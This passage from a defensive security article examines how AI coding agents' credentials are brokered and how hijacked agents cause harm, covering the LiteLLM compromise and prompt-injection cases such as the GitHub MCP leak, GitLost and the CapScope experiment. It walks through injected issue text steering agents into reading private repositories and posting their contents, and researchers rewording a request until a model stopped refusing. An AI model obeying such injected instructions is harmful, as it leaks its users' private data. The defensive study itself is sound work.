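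Varda and Pai's own example has this problem. They convert an MCP server for Cloudflare's documentation into four methods. Three read or search the documentation and code of one project, and the fourth fetches content from any web address. The isolate has no network access, but code inside it can use the fourth method to make the MCP server contact an attacker's site, with data from the sandbox included in the address. The code still can't read a token, but this method removes much of the protection against sending data out that blocking the network provided.

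Interfaces generated from OpenAPI, a standard format for describing web services, raise a similar problem. Cloudflare's *Code Mode API reference* says that Code Mode gives each of these interfaces one method for every operation in the description, plus a general `request` method that accepts a path, an HTTP method, headers and a body. If acme built its GitHub interface this way with the engineer's token, the agent could request a file from acme/billing as easily as through the proxy.

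Cloudflare does give developers ways to narrow these interfaces. A developer can mark a method as needing approval, and Code Mode then pauses the program before the call until the application approves or rejects it. Code Mode also records each call with its arguments, which is easier to read than a log of web requests. The developer writes the function behind `request` and can make it refuse certain paths. But this function then has to interpret paths, headers and bodies composed by the agent's code, which Varda wanted to avoid.

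A wrapper can also give too much access through what it returns. Under Cap'n Web, a method can return another object with its own methods. Suppose acme changed `readIssue` to return an object for the issue's author, and that object could list and open the author's repositories. The agent could then open the repositories of anyone who had filed an issue it could read. If the engineer had filed one, the agent could get from acme/app to acme/billing. To know what an agent can reach, acme has to check the object it passed in and every object that the methods can return.

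## Where should the key be kept, and what if that place is attacked?

Acme's proxy and its triage object both keep the engineer's token in a broker outside the sandbox. With one agent and one token, the broker holds only what the sandbox used to hold. But a company with many agents and users may run one broker for all of them, and an attacker who takes over that broker can steal every key in it.

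### Three models for a broker

Kenneth Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, describes three ways for a broker to give an agent access to a service:

- In model A, the broker keeps the key, adds it to each request and passes back the response, as acme's proxy does.
- In model B, the broker uses its long-lived key to obtain a temporary token with narrow permissions and gives this to the agent, which calls the service directly. The token expires within seconds or minutes. GitHub and the large cloud companies already issue tokens of this type.
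- In model C, the broker gives the agent the real key and revokes it when the task ends or the time runs out. If the revocation fails, the key may stay valid indefinitely. Hartman accepts this only for old services that offer no alternative.

The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper posted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Individuals can post such drafts without the IETF's endorsement. Hartman had published only one version, dated 29 March 2026 and due to expire on 30 September. By late August, no IETF working group had adopted it. Others have proposed designs for the same problem, including Sweeney (2026) in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*.

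Hartman recommends model B wherever the service supports it. Under model A, every call goes through the broker, which adds delay, can become a bottleneck and cuts off all the agents if it fails. The broker also has to handle each service's request format.

Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* describes an agent that reads performance data from Amazon's cloud, queries a database, opens a ticket and alerts staff on Slack. Without a broker, the agent holds four long-lived credentials at once. Under model B, it requests a token from the broker for each step, and the first token only allows it to read the performance data, for 60 seconds. Hartman argues that someone who hijacks the agent during this first step can't get into the database because the agent has no credential for it yet, but the hijacked agent can request one. The broker approves routine, low-risk requests automatically,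 so it would refuse only if the request broke a rule or looked unusual for that agent.

Hartman also divides the broker into two programs, one that decides on requests and one that delivers tokens:

1. The agent sends a signed request that names the service, the action and how long it needs access.
2. The deciding program checks the agent's identity and compares the request with the company's policy and the agent's past behaviour. For riskier requests, it asks a person.
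3. If it approves, it sends a signed approval to the delivering program.
4. The delivering program takes the long-lived key from a vault, uses it to obtain a temporary token, erases the key from memory and gives the agent the token.

The request includes the agent's reason for wanting access, but only for investigators to read later. The program that decides whether to grant access has to ignore it, since a hijacked agent could write whatever reason was most likely to get approved.

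An attacker who controls the deciding program can approve tokens but never sees a long-lived key. The delivering program is a more valuable target because it handles the real keys. It also checks the approvals, so an attacker who controls it could skip that check and request any other keys the vault's rules allow. Hartman rates this threat as critical and concedes that a key has to be in the program's memory at least briefly.

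### Proof of a second key

A short lifetime doesn't protect a token that the agent can post in a comment, because a program checking the comments every few seconds could use even a 60-second token before it expires.

Hartman therefore wants tokens that work only for the agent that requested them. The draft uses DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), defined in internet standard RFC 9449. The agent creates a private key and a matching public key, and gives the public key to the broker, which binds the token to it. For each request, the agent creates a signature with its private key and sends the signature with the token. The service checks both and rejects a token without a valid signature.

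A thief can't use the token without its private key, but Hartman notes that a thief who copies both can. Prompt injection makes this a serious limitation, because an agent that can read its token can often read a private key stored beside it, and could post both in a comment. The protection is stronger if a separate program keeps the private key and signs requests for the agent. A hijacked agent could still get its own requests signed, but a stranger with a copy of the token couldn't.

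### The case for model A

In July 2026, Christian Posta argued in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* that Hartman's preference for model B is backward for most companies. DPoP works only if the service issues tokens bound to a key and checks the signature on every request. According to Posta, services don't make this check for GitHub's personal access tokens, ordinary API keys or most tokens for online business software. In those cases, model B leaves an ordinary, though short-lived, bearer credential in the sandbox.

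Posta's employer, Solo.io, sells a gateway that follows model A, so the conclusion suits the company. But the argument rests on how existing services treat their tokens, which others can verify.

The two also overlap. If a service doesn't support DPoP, the broker in the full version of Hartman's design checks the agent's signature and then adds the real key itself, which is model A. If Posta is right about GitHub, a company that followed the full draft would use a proxy for GitHub too. But the draft's minimum version leaves out DPoP, so a company that implemented only that version would give its agents plain bearer tokens.

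A broker can also obtain a narrow, short-lived token and add it to requests without giving it to the agent. The open-source version of Posta's gateway does this for services that accept the company's login token in exchange for one of their own. Red Hat's *The last mile* recommends starting with services such as Amazon's, which can enforce narrow permissions themselves, and using a filtering proxy for the others. At acme, the token that the Worker uses for acme/app after set-up could be a short-lived one of this kind.

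GitHub and Slack don't accept a company's login token in exchange for an access token. Each user has to approve access in a browser, and the gateway then has to store the token it receives. Posta acknowledges that the resulting database of every user's tokens is a valuable target.

### The LiteLLM compromise

Hartman and Posta both cite LiteLLM as a warning. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets programs call many companies' AI models through one interface. It holds the API keys for those companies and gives each program a "virtual key" that works only with the gateway.

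On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM package on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. They got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its CI system. LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that LiteLLM installed Trivy without pinning it to a specific version, so it ran a compromised copy. All the CI steps shared one environment, which held the long-lived publishing credentials as environment variables. The compromised scanner could read these credentials, and the attackers used them to upload the malicious versions.

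Version 1.82.7 ran the malicious code only when a program loaded the gateway part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 ran it whenever Python started, even during installation, according to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*. Both collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers. The attack was discovered because a bug in 1.82.8 made the malicious code start copies of itself until they overwhelmed the computer.

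Accounts of the scale differ. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts over 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined the packages. LiteLLM puts that period at about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine, so its figures are probably the most reliable. The number of victims is harder to estimate because one automated job can download a package many times.

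Hartman also gives a much larger estimate of 300 gigabytes of stolen credentials affecting 500,000 corporate identities. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes similar numbers to outside sources and applies them to the attackers' whole campaign, which also hit other software. It also describes the 500,000 as machines in one place and as credentials in another. The figure is therefore weak evidence about LiteLLM.

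Some of the damage is better documented. The AI recruiting company Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. In June, Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) told the experts it recruits that the incident had affected their personal information. A 153-gigabyte set of stolen credentials appeared in August, and CybelAngel's *The LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) links it to more than 2,000 organisations.

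The LiteLLM attack supports Hartman's argument less well than the draft suggests. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attack did not affect customers who used its cloud service or ran the official gateway image, which pinned its dependency versions. The malware stole from any machine that ran it, whether or not the machine was a gateway. A gateway that ran it could lose the keys for every AI company it connected to, but nobody has published how many gateways ran it.

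LiteLLM has since begun moving to short-lived publishing tokens, as Cline did. FutureSearch believes PyPI's system for issuing them would have prevented the attack. That may be too optimistic, because a malicious scanner running beside the publishing step could steal a fresh token and use it immediately. LiteLLM is also separating scanning from publishing, which addresses this risk.

A month later, someone attacked running gateways. LiteLLM put the key a caller presented into a database query before checking it, so a caller could send database commands instead of a key. Clark (2026) reports in *CVE-2026-42208* that the security company Sysdig saw the first attempt 36 hours after the flaw appeared in GitHub's public database of vulnerabilities. The attacker directly targeted the tables that hold the virtual keys, the AI companies' keys and the gateway's environment variables. Sysdig saw no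 sign that the attacker used any stolen key.

The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including the clean version LiteLLM released after the March attack. A security firm's report, *33K Exposed LiteLLM Deployments and the C2 Servers*, puts the number of LiteLLM deployments exposed to the internet at about 33,000, though not all of them would have had the flaw.

### Encrypting the stored keys

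A broker can encrypt the keys it stores, but it has to decrypt them to use them, so encryption alone doesn't protect them from an attacker who controls the program that does the decrypting. In the second part of the series, Posta therefore asks how much of the store such an attacker could read, which depends on where the company keeps the master key and who can approve its use.

In Solo.io's gateway, a program called the controller manages the stored tokens. It encrypts each token with a new key, used only for that token, and then encrypts that key with a master key. To read a token, the controller needs the master key to decrypt the token's key. Because the master key is used only on these small keys, it can stay in a separate service that never handles the tokens.

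| Master key | What an attacker in the controller can read | What limits the theft |
|---|---|---|
| In the same computer cluster as the controller | Every token, even after losing access to the controller | Nothing |
| In Amazon's key management service | Every token, while the access lasts | Amazon logs each decryption, and the company can withdraw permission |
| In Amazon's service, with separate approval for each decryption | Only tokens that a current user request needs | The controller can't approve its own decryptions |

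Even the first arrangement protects against someone who copies only the database. But Posta considers it unfit for production, because an attacker who breaks into the controller can copy the master key and decrypt everything later on another machine.

In the second arrangement, the master key never leaves Amazon's service, so the attacker has to keep access to the controller and request decryptions one at a time, though a program can do this quickly. Posta warns that the attacker may finish before anyone responds, and recommends alerts for unusual numbers of decryptions. The company can also plant fake tokens in the store. Nobody has a legitimate reason to read these tokens, so any attempt to do so suggests an attack.

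In the third arrangement, the controller has no standing permission to decrypt. For each request, it needs a short-lived grant from a separate approval service, which has no access to the stored tokens. The approval service checks the user's login token and a signed, single-use message from the gateway showing that the request is recent. It then requests a grant from Amazon that covers only that user's stored token. Amazon's service compares the grant with the owner recorded when the controller encrypted the token, so a grant for Alice can't be used to decrypt Bob's token.

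This arrangement goes further than the split in Hartman's draft, because Amazon's service will not decrypt without the grant, even if an attacker has rewritten the controller. An attacker who takes over both the controller and the approval service can still read everything. Posta also assumes that the gateway is intact, since the gateway signs the messages and handles the tokens in use. The arrangement is slower and adds another service to protect. Posta later found that Amazon's grants stop scaling and proposed a variant.

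### Smaller brokers and protected hardware

Hartman recommends running the program that delivers the key without a shell and with limited network access. An allowlist is more useful for a broker than for an agent, because the broker usually needs to contact only a few known services and doesn't run code that strangers can influence. The LiteLLM malware sent the data it stole to domains that imitated those of LiteLLM and a security company. A gateway that could contact only AI companies' servers would have blocked those uploads.

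A smaller broker also has fewer places for mistakes. LiteLLM has a database, budgets, an administration page and support for dozens of AI companies, whereas acme's triage object has two methods. Some bugs come from translating requests. The open-source agentgateway, on which Solo.io's product is based, had a flaw that let the arguments of a tool call change the path, query or headers of the request it sent to a service. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the project, version 0.12.0 fixed this by keeping each argument in its intended field. Acme guards against the same kind of flaw by checking that an issue number is a number.

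Pinning dependency versions is an easy precaution for any broker. FutureSearch found that 88 per cent of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM would have allowed a malicious version to be installed. PyPI also suggests waiting a few days before installing new releases, except for security fixes.

Hartman recommends storing long-lived keys in a hardware security module, a device that can use a key without revealing it. This suits keys that sign or decrypt data, but a bearer token has to leave the device because the service expects to receive the token itself. For these tokens, the broker can instead run in a hardware enclave, an area of memory that the processor hides from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. An enclave protects the token from someone who has taken over the machine, but not from malicious code inside the broker. If the March version of LiteLLM had been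 running in an enclave, its malware would still have had access to the keys.

### Escape from the sandbox

An attacker might also reach the broker by breaking out of the sandbox. How hard this is depends on the type of sandbox. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from other virtual machines on the same hardware. Containers share the host's operating system. The V8 JavaScript engine separates Cloudflare's isolates, and an isolate often runs on the same machine, and even the same thread, as the Worker that created it. At acme, that Worker is the loader, which holds the token.

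Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, and that isolates are harder to secure because they give an attacker more to work with. Cloudflare therefore adds further protection:

- It installs V8 security fixes within hours, which it says is faster than Chrome.
- It puts a second sandbox around the isolates and separates customers according to how risky they seem.
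- It uses a processor feature that restricts which parts of memory a program can access.
- It has developed defences against Spectre, a type of attack that works out secret data from tiny differences in the processor's timing.
- It scans code for malicious patterns, and blocks it or isolates it further.

This is Cloudflare's own account, and it gives no figures on how often code has escaped. Varda and colleagues also argue that heavier sandboxes carry a risk in practice because developers may be tempted to reuse them. Containers take hundreds of milliseconds to start and use hundreds of megabytes of memory, so a developer might run several tasks in one. Code from a hijacked task could then affect the next task.

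To escape from an isolate, the stranger at acme would need an unpatched flaw in V8 and a way past the other layers, which is much harder than persuading a model to read an environment variable. A company whose broker holds thousands of valuable tokens may still prefer to run agents in virtual machines and put the broker on separate hardware. Acme has a simpler option for its triage object, which is to replace the engineer's token with one that works only on acme/app, as it could with the proxy. Code that escaped would then find no token in the loader that works on acme/billing.

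## What can a hijacked agent still do without the key?

Keeping the key in a broker stops an attacker from copying it and using it later on another computer. But while a hijacked agent is running, it can still make any call the broker allows.

An attacker can do less with a hijacked agent than with a stolen key. The s1ngularity attackers had real GitHub tokens, so they could publish thousands of private repositories with their own scripts. Without a token, an attacker has to get each request past the model and the broker, and has to stop when the run ends. But on a public project, a stranger can often start another run by filing another issue. Some damage also outlasts the run. Acme can delete a public comment that quotes a private file, but not the copies people have already made.

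### Four kinds of harm

Suppose acme still uses the proxy that adds the engineer's token to every request to GitHub. A stranger who hijacks the triage agent can then harm acme in four ways.

The agent can make destructive or false writes. If the engineer can delete branches and close issues, so can the agent. False writes need much less access. Even with the triage object, which allows only one comment, the agent could announce under acme's name that a real security bug doesn't exist, or send users to a fake update. GitHub lists spam and objectionable links among the harms an agent can do without secrets.

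The agent can also read private data and post it publicly, as it did with the file from acme/billing. The comment contains no credential, so a credential scanner does not flag it.

A third harm is to acme's budget, since acme pays for every model call and a broker that adds the model key will add it to pointless calls too. The stranger could keep the agent busy for as long as the run lasts, or have it do unrelated work and post the answer. GitHub also limits how many API requests an account can make per hour, so too many requests with the engineer's token could block the engineer's other programs. Known attacks on coding agents have mostly targeted secrets and data, so there is less evidence about this harm than about the others.

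Finally, the agent can plant code that runs later with more authority. The attack on Cline did this through a shared cache. At acme, the agent could use the engineer's token to change a build script in acme/app. The next release job would run the changed script with publishing credentials that the agent never had.

### The GitHub MCP leak

In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, show how an agent can publish private data without any token leaking. They attacked an agent that used GitHub's official MCP server. This server gives an agent tools for reading and changing repositories, and uses the access of whoever connected it.

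The researchers created a public repository with a simple Pac-Man game and several private ones with personal projects. They connected the server to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, with Claude 4 Opus as the model. The attack then went as follows:

1. The attacker filed an issue on the Pac-Man repository, which anyone with a GitHub account could do. It looked like a suggestion to give the author more recognition, and told the agent to collect information from the author's other repositories.
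2. The owner asked the agent to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent called a tool to fetch the issues, and the attacker's text became part of the model's input.
4. The model followed the text and called the tools for reading the private repositories. GitHub returned the files because the owner had access to them.
5. The agent opened a pull request on the public repository and included what it had found.

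Anyone could then read the names of the owner's private repositories, a plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

The server had no bug that GitHub could have patched to prevent this. The owner was entitled to make every call, and only the combination was harmful. Willison, in a post also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, points out that this one server supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta: access to private repositories, untrusted content in strangers' issues, and a way to send data out through pull requests.

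Invariant Labs also reports that many off-the-shelf injection detectors miss this attack. Claude 4 Opus was new at the time, and later models resist injected text better. The same issue might therefore fail today, but one worded differently might still work.

### What GitHub and its users changed

GitHub (2025) made its first change in August, when it began scanning the tool calls that agents send to public repositories through its hosted MCP server. The server blocks any call that contains a recognisable secret, but the user can choose to send it anyway. GitHub warns that this doesn't stop leaks of other data. It would not have stopped the Pac-Man leak, because the scan only detects secrets such as tokens and the leaked data was a salary.

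In December, GitHub (2025) added two measures against injected text. The server now removes invisible characters, hidden HTML and hidden parts of code blocks before the model receives an issue or pull request. This filtering is on by default, but it doesn't remove visible instructions.

The other measure, lockdown mode, is stricter, but users have to turn it on. In public repositories, it hides text written by anyone without push access (permission to change the code directly). The agent gets an error if it tries to read an outsider's issue, and the server leaves outsiders' comments out of its results. Lockdown mode would have stopped the attack at step 3.

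The filter also blocks a lot of legitimate work. When a developer proposed a similar one in 2025, DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* called it "interesting but crude", since it would probably remove many useful contributions. For acme's triage agent it would remove nearly all of them, because the agent's job is to read strangers' bug reports.

Lockdown mode later turned out to have a flaw. When several people shared one server, it could reuse information about a repository obtained through one user's access when handling another user's requests. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, the server could then treat an outsider's text as safe and pass it to the model.

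Invariant Labs recommends that users limit an agent to one repository per session. A program between the agent and the MCP server can enforce this by refusing any call that names a different repository from earlier calls in the session. With this rule, the agent in the demonstration could have read the malicious issue but not the private repositories. The rule is a simple form of data-flow tracking. Invariant Labs sells software that applies such rules, but this one is short enough for a company to write itself.

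The rule interferes with tasks that involve two repositories, such as acme's, unless a trusted program fetches the second repository's files before the session starts.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub designed Agentic Workflows on the assumption that someone will hijack the agent, and that the agent will then try to read and write things it shouldn't and misuse the channels it has been given. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the product left preview on 28 October and is open to every repository on github.com.

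A maintainer describes the task in plain English, and a compiler turns the description into a GitHub Actions workflow with separate jobs. The agent runs in a container without secrets. A separate trusted container adds the API key to model calls, and another holds the GitHub token and gives the agent read-only tools.

The agent therefore can't change anything on GitHub directly. If it wants to post a comment, it submits the text to a component called safe outputs, which stores the request in a buffer. After the agent exits, other jobs check the stored requests and carry out the ones that pass.

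Suppose acme rebuilds its triage agent this way. It allows one comment per run and supplies a token that can read only acme/app. A stranger files an issue that tells the agent to close every open issue, publish a file from acme/billing and post a link to a malicious download. The run goes through the stages in GitHub's *Security Architecture*:

1. **Checking who started the run.** A job checks whether the person has a suitable role. Acme has to let strangers through here, because the agent exists to read their reports.
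2. **Cleaning the input.** Another job replaces links to unapproved sites with "(redacted)", shortens very long text and disables HTML tags. The instructions are ordinary English, so they remain.
3. **Running the agent.** The model follows the instructions. It has no tool for closing issues. It asks for the file from acme/billing, and GitHub refuses because the token doesn't cover that repository. It then submits two comments that tell readers to install the malicious download.
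4. **Masking secrets.** When the agent finishes, the same job searches the output files for the workflow's secrets and masks them. It finds only exact copies, so an encoded secret would get through, but this agent had none to encode.
5. **Looking for threats.** A separate job gives the output to a second AI agent, which looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. If this agent reports a threat, the workflow stops and nothing reaches GitHub.
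6. **Applying the writes.** If the output passes, fixed checks reject the second comment and remove the link from the first. A job with permission to write to issues then posts what is left.

The stranger can get at most one misleading comment posted, and it can't contain a link. The comment could still name a malicious package for readers to look up.

The fixed checks are more dependable than the threat detector. A limit of one comment, for example, applies no matter what the agent has read. The detector is a prompted model that runs by default on the same AI engine as the agent. It reads text that a hijacked agent wrote, so an attacker might be able to mislead both the agent and the detector.

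GitHub also applies a filter similar to lockdown mode. In public repositories, the agent's GitHub tools by default return only content from the repository's owners, members and collaborators. Acme can loosen this filter for its triage agent, or have a trusted reviewer label each issue that the agent may read.

### GitLost

The run at acme turned out well partly because acme had replaced the engineer's token. In July 2026, Sasi Levi's *GitLost* described what can happen when a workflow has wider access. Levi and colleagues at the security company Noma set up an agentic workflow that started whenever an issue was assigned. The agent could post a comment and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

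Agentic Workflows doesn't grant access to other repositories by default. According to GitHub, the maintainer has to supply a personal access token that covers them.

The researchers filed an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. After an automated process assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README file from a private repository and posted the contents in a public comment. The model had refused earlier versions of the request but complied after the researchers reworded it.

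Safe outputs didn't block the comment because the maintainer had allowed comments, the agent posted only one, and a README isn't a secret in the way a key or token is. The outcome was the same as in the Pac-Man leak a year earlier, although GitHub had since built a much more careful system around the agent.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak mainly to a workflow with too many permissions, and notes that Noma attacked only its own repositories. That explanation seems right, but people grant such permissions for ordinary reasons, as Acme's engineer did because the tests needed one file.

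Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing and suggested adding a warning to the documentation. As of 8 July, GitHub had not added one or changed the code, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*.

### What Agentic Workflows prevents

| Harm | What limits it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive or false writes | The agent can request only the types and number of writes that the maintainer allows | False statements in an allowed comment |
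| Publishing private data | The read token's permissions | Anything the token can read may appear in an allowed comment |
| Spending and quota abuse | A default cap of $10 per run | Repeated runs |
| Planting code | The agent can't push code, and the detector examines proposed changes | Malicious changes that a maintainer accepts |

The design protects best against destructive writes. If a maintainer never allows the agent to delete anything, it doesn't matter how an attacker words the request.

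Rojas reports that an AI Credit costs $0.01 and that a run can use 1,000 of them by default, which caps spending at $10 per run. A stranger who files 100 issues could still cost acme up to $1,000, unless acme also limits how often the workflow runs. GitHub cautions that its model proxy doesn't authenticate individual programs in the agent's container. Any code the agent runs there may be able to make model calls at acme's expense.

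Planted code has to go through more steps than it did at Cline. If acme lets the agent propose code, a separate job opens the pull request, and the release job won't run the change until somebody merges it. But in GitHub's outline, the agent's job restores a cache at the start and saves it at the end. Cline's attacker planted code through a cache, so acme should make sure its release job doesn't load anything the agent's job saved.

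Maintainers can also accidentally weaken the protections. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. If acme gave the agent's own job permission to write, the agent could skip the buffer. If acme added a job that acted on the agent's output without checking it, an attacker could use that job much as Meged used the second Codex run in OpenAI's workflow.

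### Human approval

Having a person approve the agent's actions can also limit these harms. The MCP standard recommends that humans approve tool calls, and Claude Desktop asks before each one by default. In the Pac-Man demonstration, a careful owner could have stopped the leak when the agent asked to read private repositories during a task about a public one, or later when it asked to open a pull request that mentioned a salary.

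People often stop reading these requests. Invariant Labs reports that many users choose "Always Allow" and no longer monitor individual actions, though it gives no figures. DevClass attributes this to confirmation fatigue. A prompt protects the user only if they check every detail of the action, which becomes a burden when an agent works intensively.

A developer who spent 10 seconds checking each of 200 tool calls would need 33 minutes, which could be longer than doing the task by hand. Given how rarely Nakibly and Babo found hidden attacks, the developer might approve many thousands of calls before seeing a malicious one, and by then would be used to clicking yes.

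Many CI agents act without asking for human approval. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) notes that the agent in GitLost acted on incoming issues without human sign-off. Agentic Workflows lets the maintainer require a reviewer before any write job runs, which is more practical because the reviewer checks a finished comment instead of hundreds of tool calls. But the run has already cost money by then, and people who report bugs have to wait until a reviewer is available.

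The reviewer also has to recognise the problem. Someone at acme would probably notice a list of salaries in a triage comment. A few lines of code from acme/billing are harder to notice, because bug reports often quote code. If the agent writes that it ran the tests and couldn't reproduce the bug, the reviewer has to rerun the tests to be sure.

A maintainer who reads an issue on the website before approving it for the agent may approve text that only the agent will see. In Guan's attack on Copilot, for example, a developer assigned an issue without seeing the instructions in its hidden HTML comment. The cleaning step in Agentic Workflows doesn't necessarily solve this. In GitHub's example, it turns the angle brackets around a hidden comment into parentheses but keeps the words, so the agent can still read them.

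Approval matters most when the agent has written code that will run with more authority than the agent has. Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* examined such a case in GitHub's Copilot, which could push changes to a project's workflow files. GitHub ran the workflows that Copilot triggered in a privileged context, and the only safeguard was that a developer with write access had to approve each run. A single careless approval could therefore let an attacker's code run with those privileges.

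If acme has little time for review, it should use that time to check changes to workflow files, build scripts and dependencies, where one mistake can expose the release credentials. It can let the agent post triage comments without review if the agent can read only public material, since the worst result is then a false comment that a maintainer can delete.

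## Does narrowing an agent's permissions reduce the damage?

A reviewer can stop a harmful action before it takes effect, and acme can also narrow the agent's permissions so that it can attempt fewer harmful actions. If the triage agent can only read acme/app and post one comment, a stranger who hijacks it is limited to the same two actions. A developer's own coding agent usually has far more permissions than any single task needs, so many of them can be removed. In an experiment by Bouras and colleagues, an injected action succeeded in 33 of 75 runs when all the agents working on a task shared one set of permissions, and in 3 of 75 when each agent had its own. The hard part is working out beforehand which permissions an agent will need.

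### Sub-agents with the same permissions

A coding agent often acts as an orchestrator, which starts sub-agents, gives each part of the task and collects the results. In tests on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions. Claude Code lets developers set a separate permission mode for a sub-agent, but the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that three of the main agent's modes override it, including auto mode, the default. OpenCode, another coding agent, gives each type of sub-agent its own tool permissions, which its harness enforces (*Inside the Scaffold*, 2026).

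Bouras and colleagues give an example of why sharing is dangerous. A developer asks for a fix to failing login tests. The runner sub-agent runs the tests, and the patcher sub-agent edits the source code. An attacker has tampered with a test so that it prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed, with instructions to put the new value in a source file. With that value in place, the attacker could forge login tokens.

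A list of forbidden actions wouldn't block this, because the agent would be editing an ordinary source file without reading any secrets or using the network. Neither would a policy written for this task, since the repair requires permission to edit source files. But only the patcher needs that permission, and the runner reads the note.

### How CapScope works

CapScope, which Bouras and colleagues built on the open-source coding agent Pi, gives each agent its own permissions. A permission has the form Cap[e, φ], where e is a type of effect (read, write or execute) and φ is a true-or-false test on a tool call's arguments. The permission covers a call if the call has effect e and its arguments pass the test. For example, a write permission for the folder src covers an edit to src/parser.py but not an edit to a file in another folder.

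Three rules govern these permissions:

1. Mint creates them. Before any agent reads a file's contents or runs a command, a separate model call receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files and folders. It predicts what the whole task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and freezes it as the task's ceiling.
2. Derive passes them on. When an agent delegates work, it proposes permissions for the sub-agent, and the harness drops any that the ceiling doesn't cover. Cap[e, φ′] is covered by Cap[e, φ] if every argument that passes φ′ also passes φ, so an agent can narrow a permission but never widen it.
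3. Invoke checks every tool call. The harness runs the call only if the agent that made it holds a permission that covers it.

The harness stores the permissions outside the text the model reads, so injected text can change what an agent requests but can't expand its permissions. Only the user can add a permission later, by approving it.

The checks also have to catch misleading paths and commands. CapScope finds the file a path actually leads to before comparing it with a permission. It also splits a compound command and checks each part, so permission to run pytest, a Python test program, doesn't extend to a second command on the same line.

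Bouras and colleagues call CapScope a reference monitor, a component that checks each action against stored permissions, rather than an object-capability system. The model still names files and commands as text, and the harness looks up whether the agent may use them. With acme's triage object, the reference itself gives access. A monitor is easier to add to a coding agent, whose tools already take paths and commands as text, but it must interpret that text correctly to enforce the permissions.

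### The CapScope experiment

The researchers used five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test. For each project, they put the same injected text in five places: the README, the AGENTS.md instruction file, a skill file (reusable instructions for an agent), a comment in the source code, and the test output. The text contained an instruction for the agent to run a utility in the project or write to one of its files. These actions could be legitimate in other maintenance work, but they weren't needed to fix the bug. Each action left a marker on the disk, so the researchers could tell whether the agent had taken it.

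The experiment compared four ways of setting permissions, with three trials of each combination, for a total of 4 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 300 runs, or 75 for each way. Every run used the Qwen3.5-flash model and the same four agents: an orchestrator, a runner, a patcher and a verifier that reran the tests.

| Permissions | Injected action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
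| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list made almost no difference because it covered familiar dangers, such as password files and destructive commands, and the injected actions involved neither. The task policy helped somewhat. Most of the improvement came with CapScope, which also gives the agents different permissions.

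Under CapScope, the model still attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, about as many as the 33 in which the action succeeded under the task policy. The harness blocked the call in most of those 34 runs.

All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, which the orchestrator normally reads. The orchestrator also writes the sub-agents' instructions and proposes their permissions. Bouras and colleagues give two possible explanations. A sub-agent may have received broader permissions than it needed, such as write access to a whole folder when its job concerned one file. Or the injected text may have influenced a sub-agent's instructions, so that the orchestrator or the harness selected a permission the attacker wanted. In both cases the action was within the task's ceiling, so Derive and Invoke allowed it.

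*Aletheia* (2026) proposes testing whether the permissions requested in instruction files like this one are necessary for the developer's task. That should expose a rule requiring the agent to read local credentials before fixing a function. The test would probably be less effective against the injected actions in the CapScope experiment, which were chosen to look like normal maintenance.

If the 75 CapScope runs were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the attack success rate would be roughly 1 to 11 per cent. But they were repeated trials on the same five projects, so the real uncertainty is larger. The drop from 33 successful attacks to 3 is still too large to attribute to chance. The experiment does not show how CapScope would perform with other models or on large projects, where an agent may need such broad permissions that little is left to withhold.

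CapScope only slightly reduced the number of finished repairs. Of the seven repairs that failed under it, two failed because the initial prediction left out permission to edit the source file. In two others, the runner found the right fix, but the fix never reached the patcher. The remaining three ran out of time, although their tests were passing at the end.

The bigger drawback was speed, since the average run took more than twice as long as with no restrictions. Part of the delay came from agents that kept retrying the injected action after a refusal, which they did in 27 of the 34 runs where they attempted it. Every run contained an injection, so the experiment doesn't show how much CapScope would slow ordinary work.

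CapScope also doesn't protect a key inside the sandbox. Its read permissions apply to the file-reading tool, but search commands such as grep can read other files. As with other command checks, permission to run pytest also lets a malicious test read an environment variable. Bouras and colleagues therefore say CapScope must be combined with a sandbox. At acme, the key would also have to stay in a broker.

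### CapSeal

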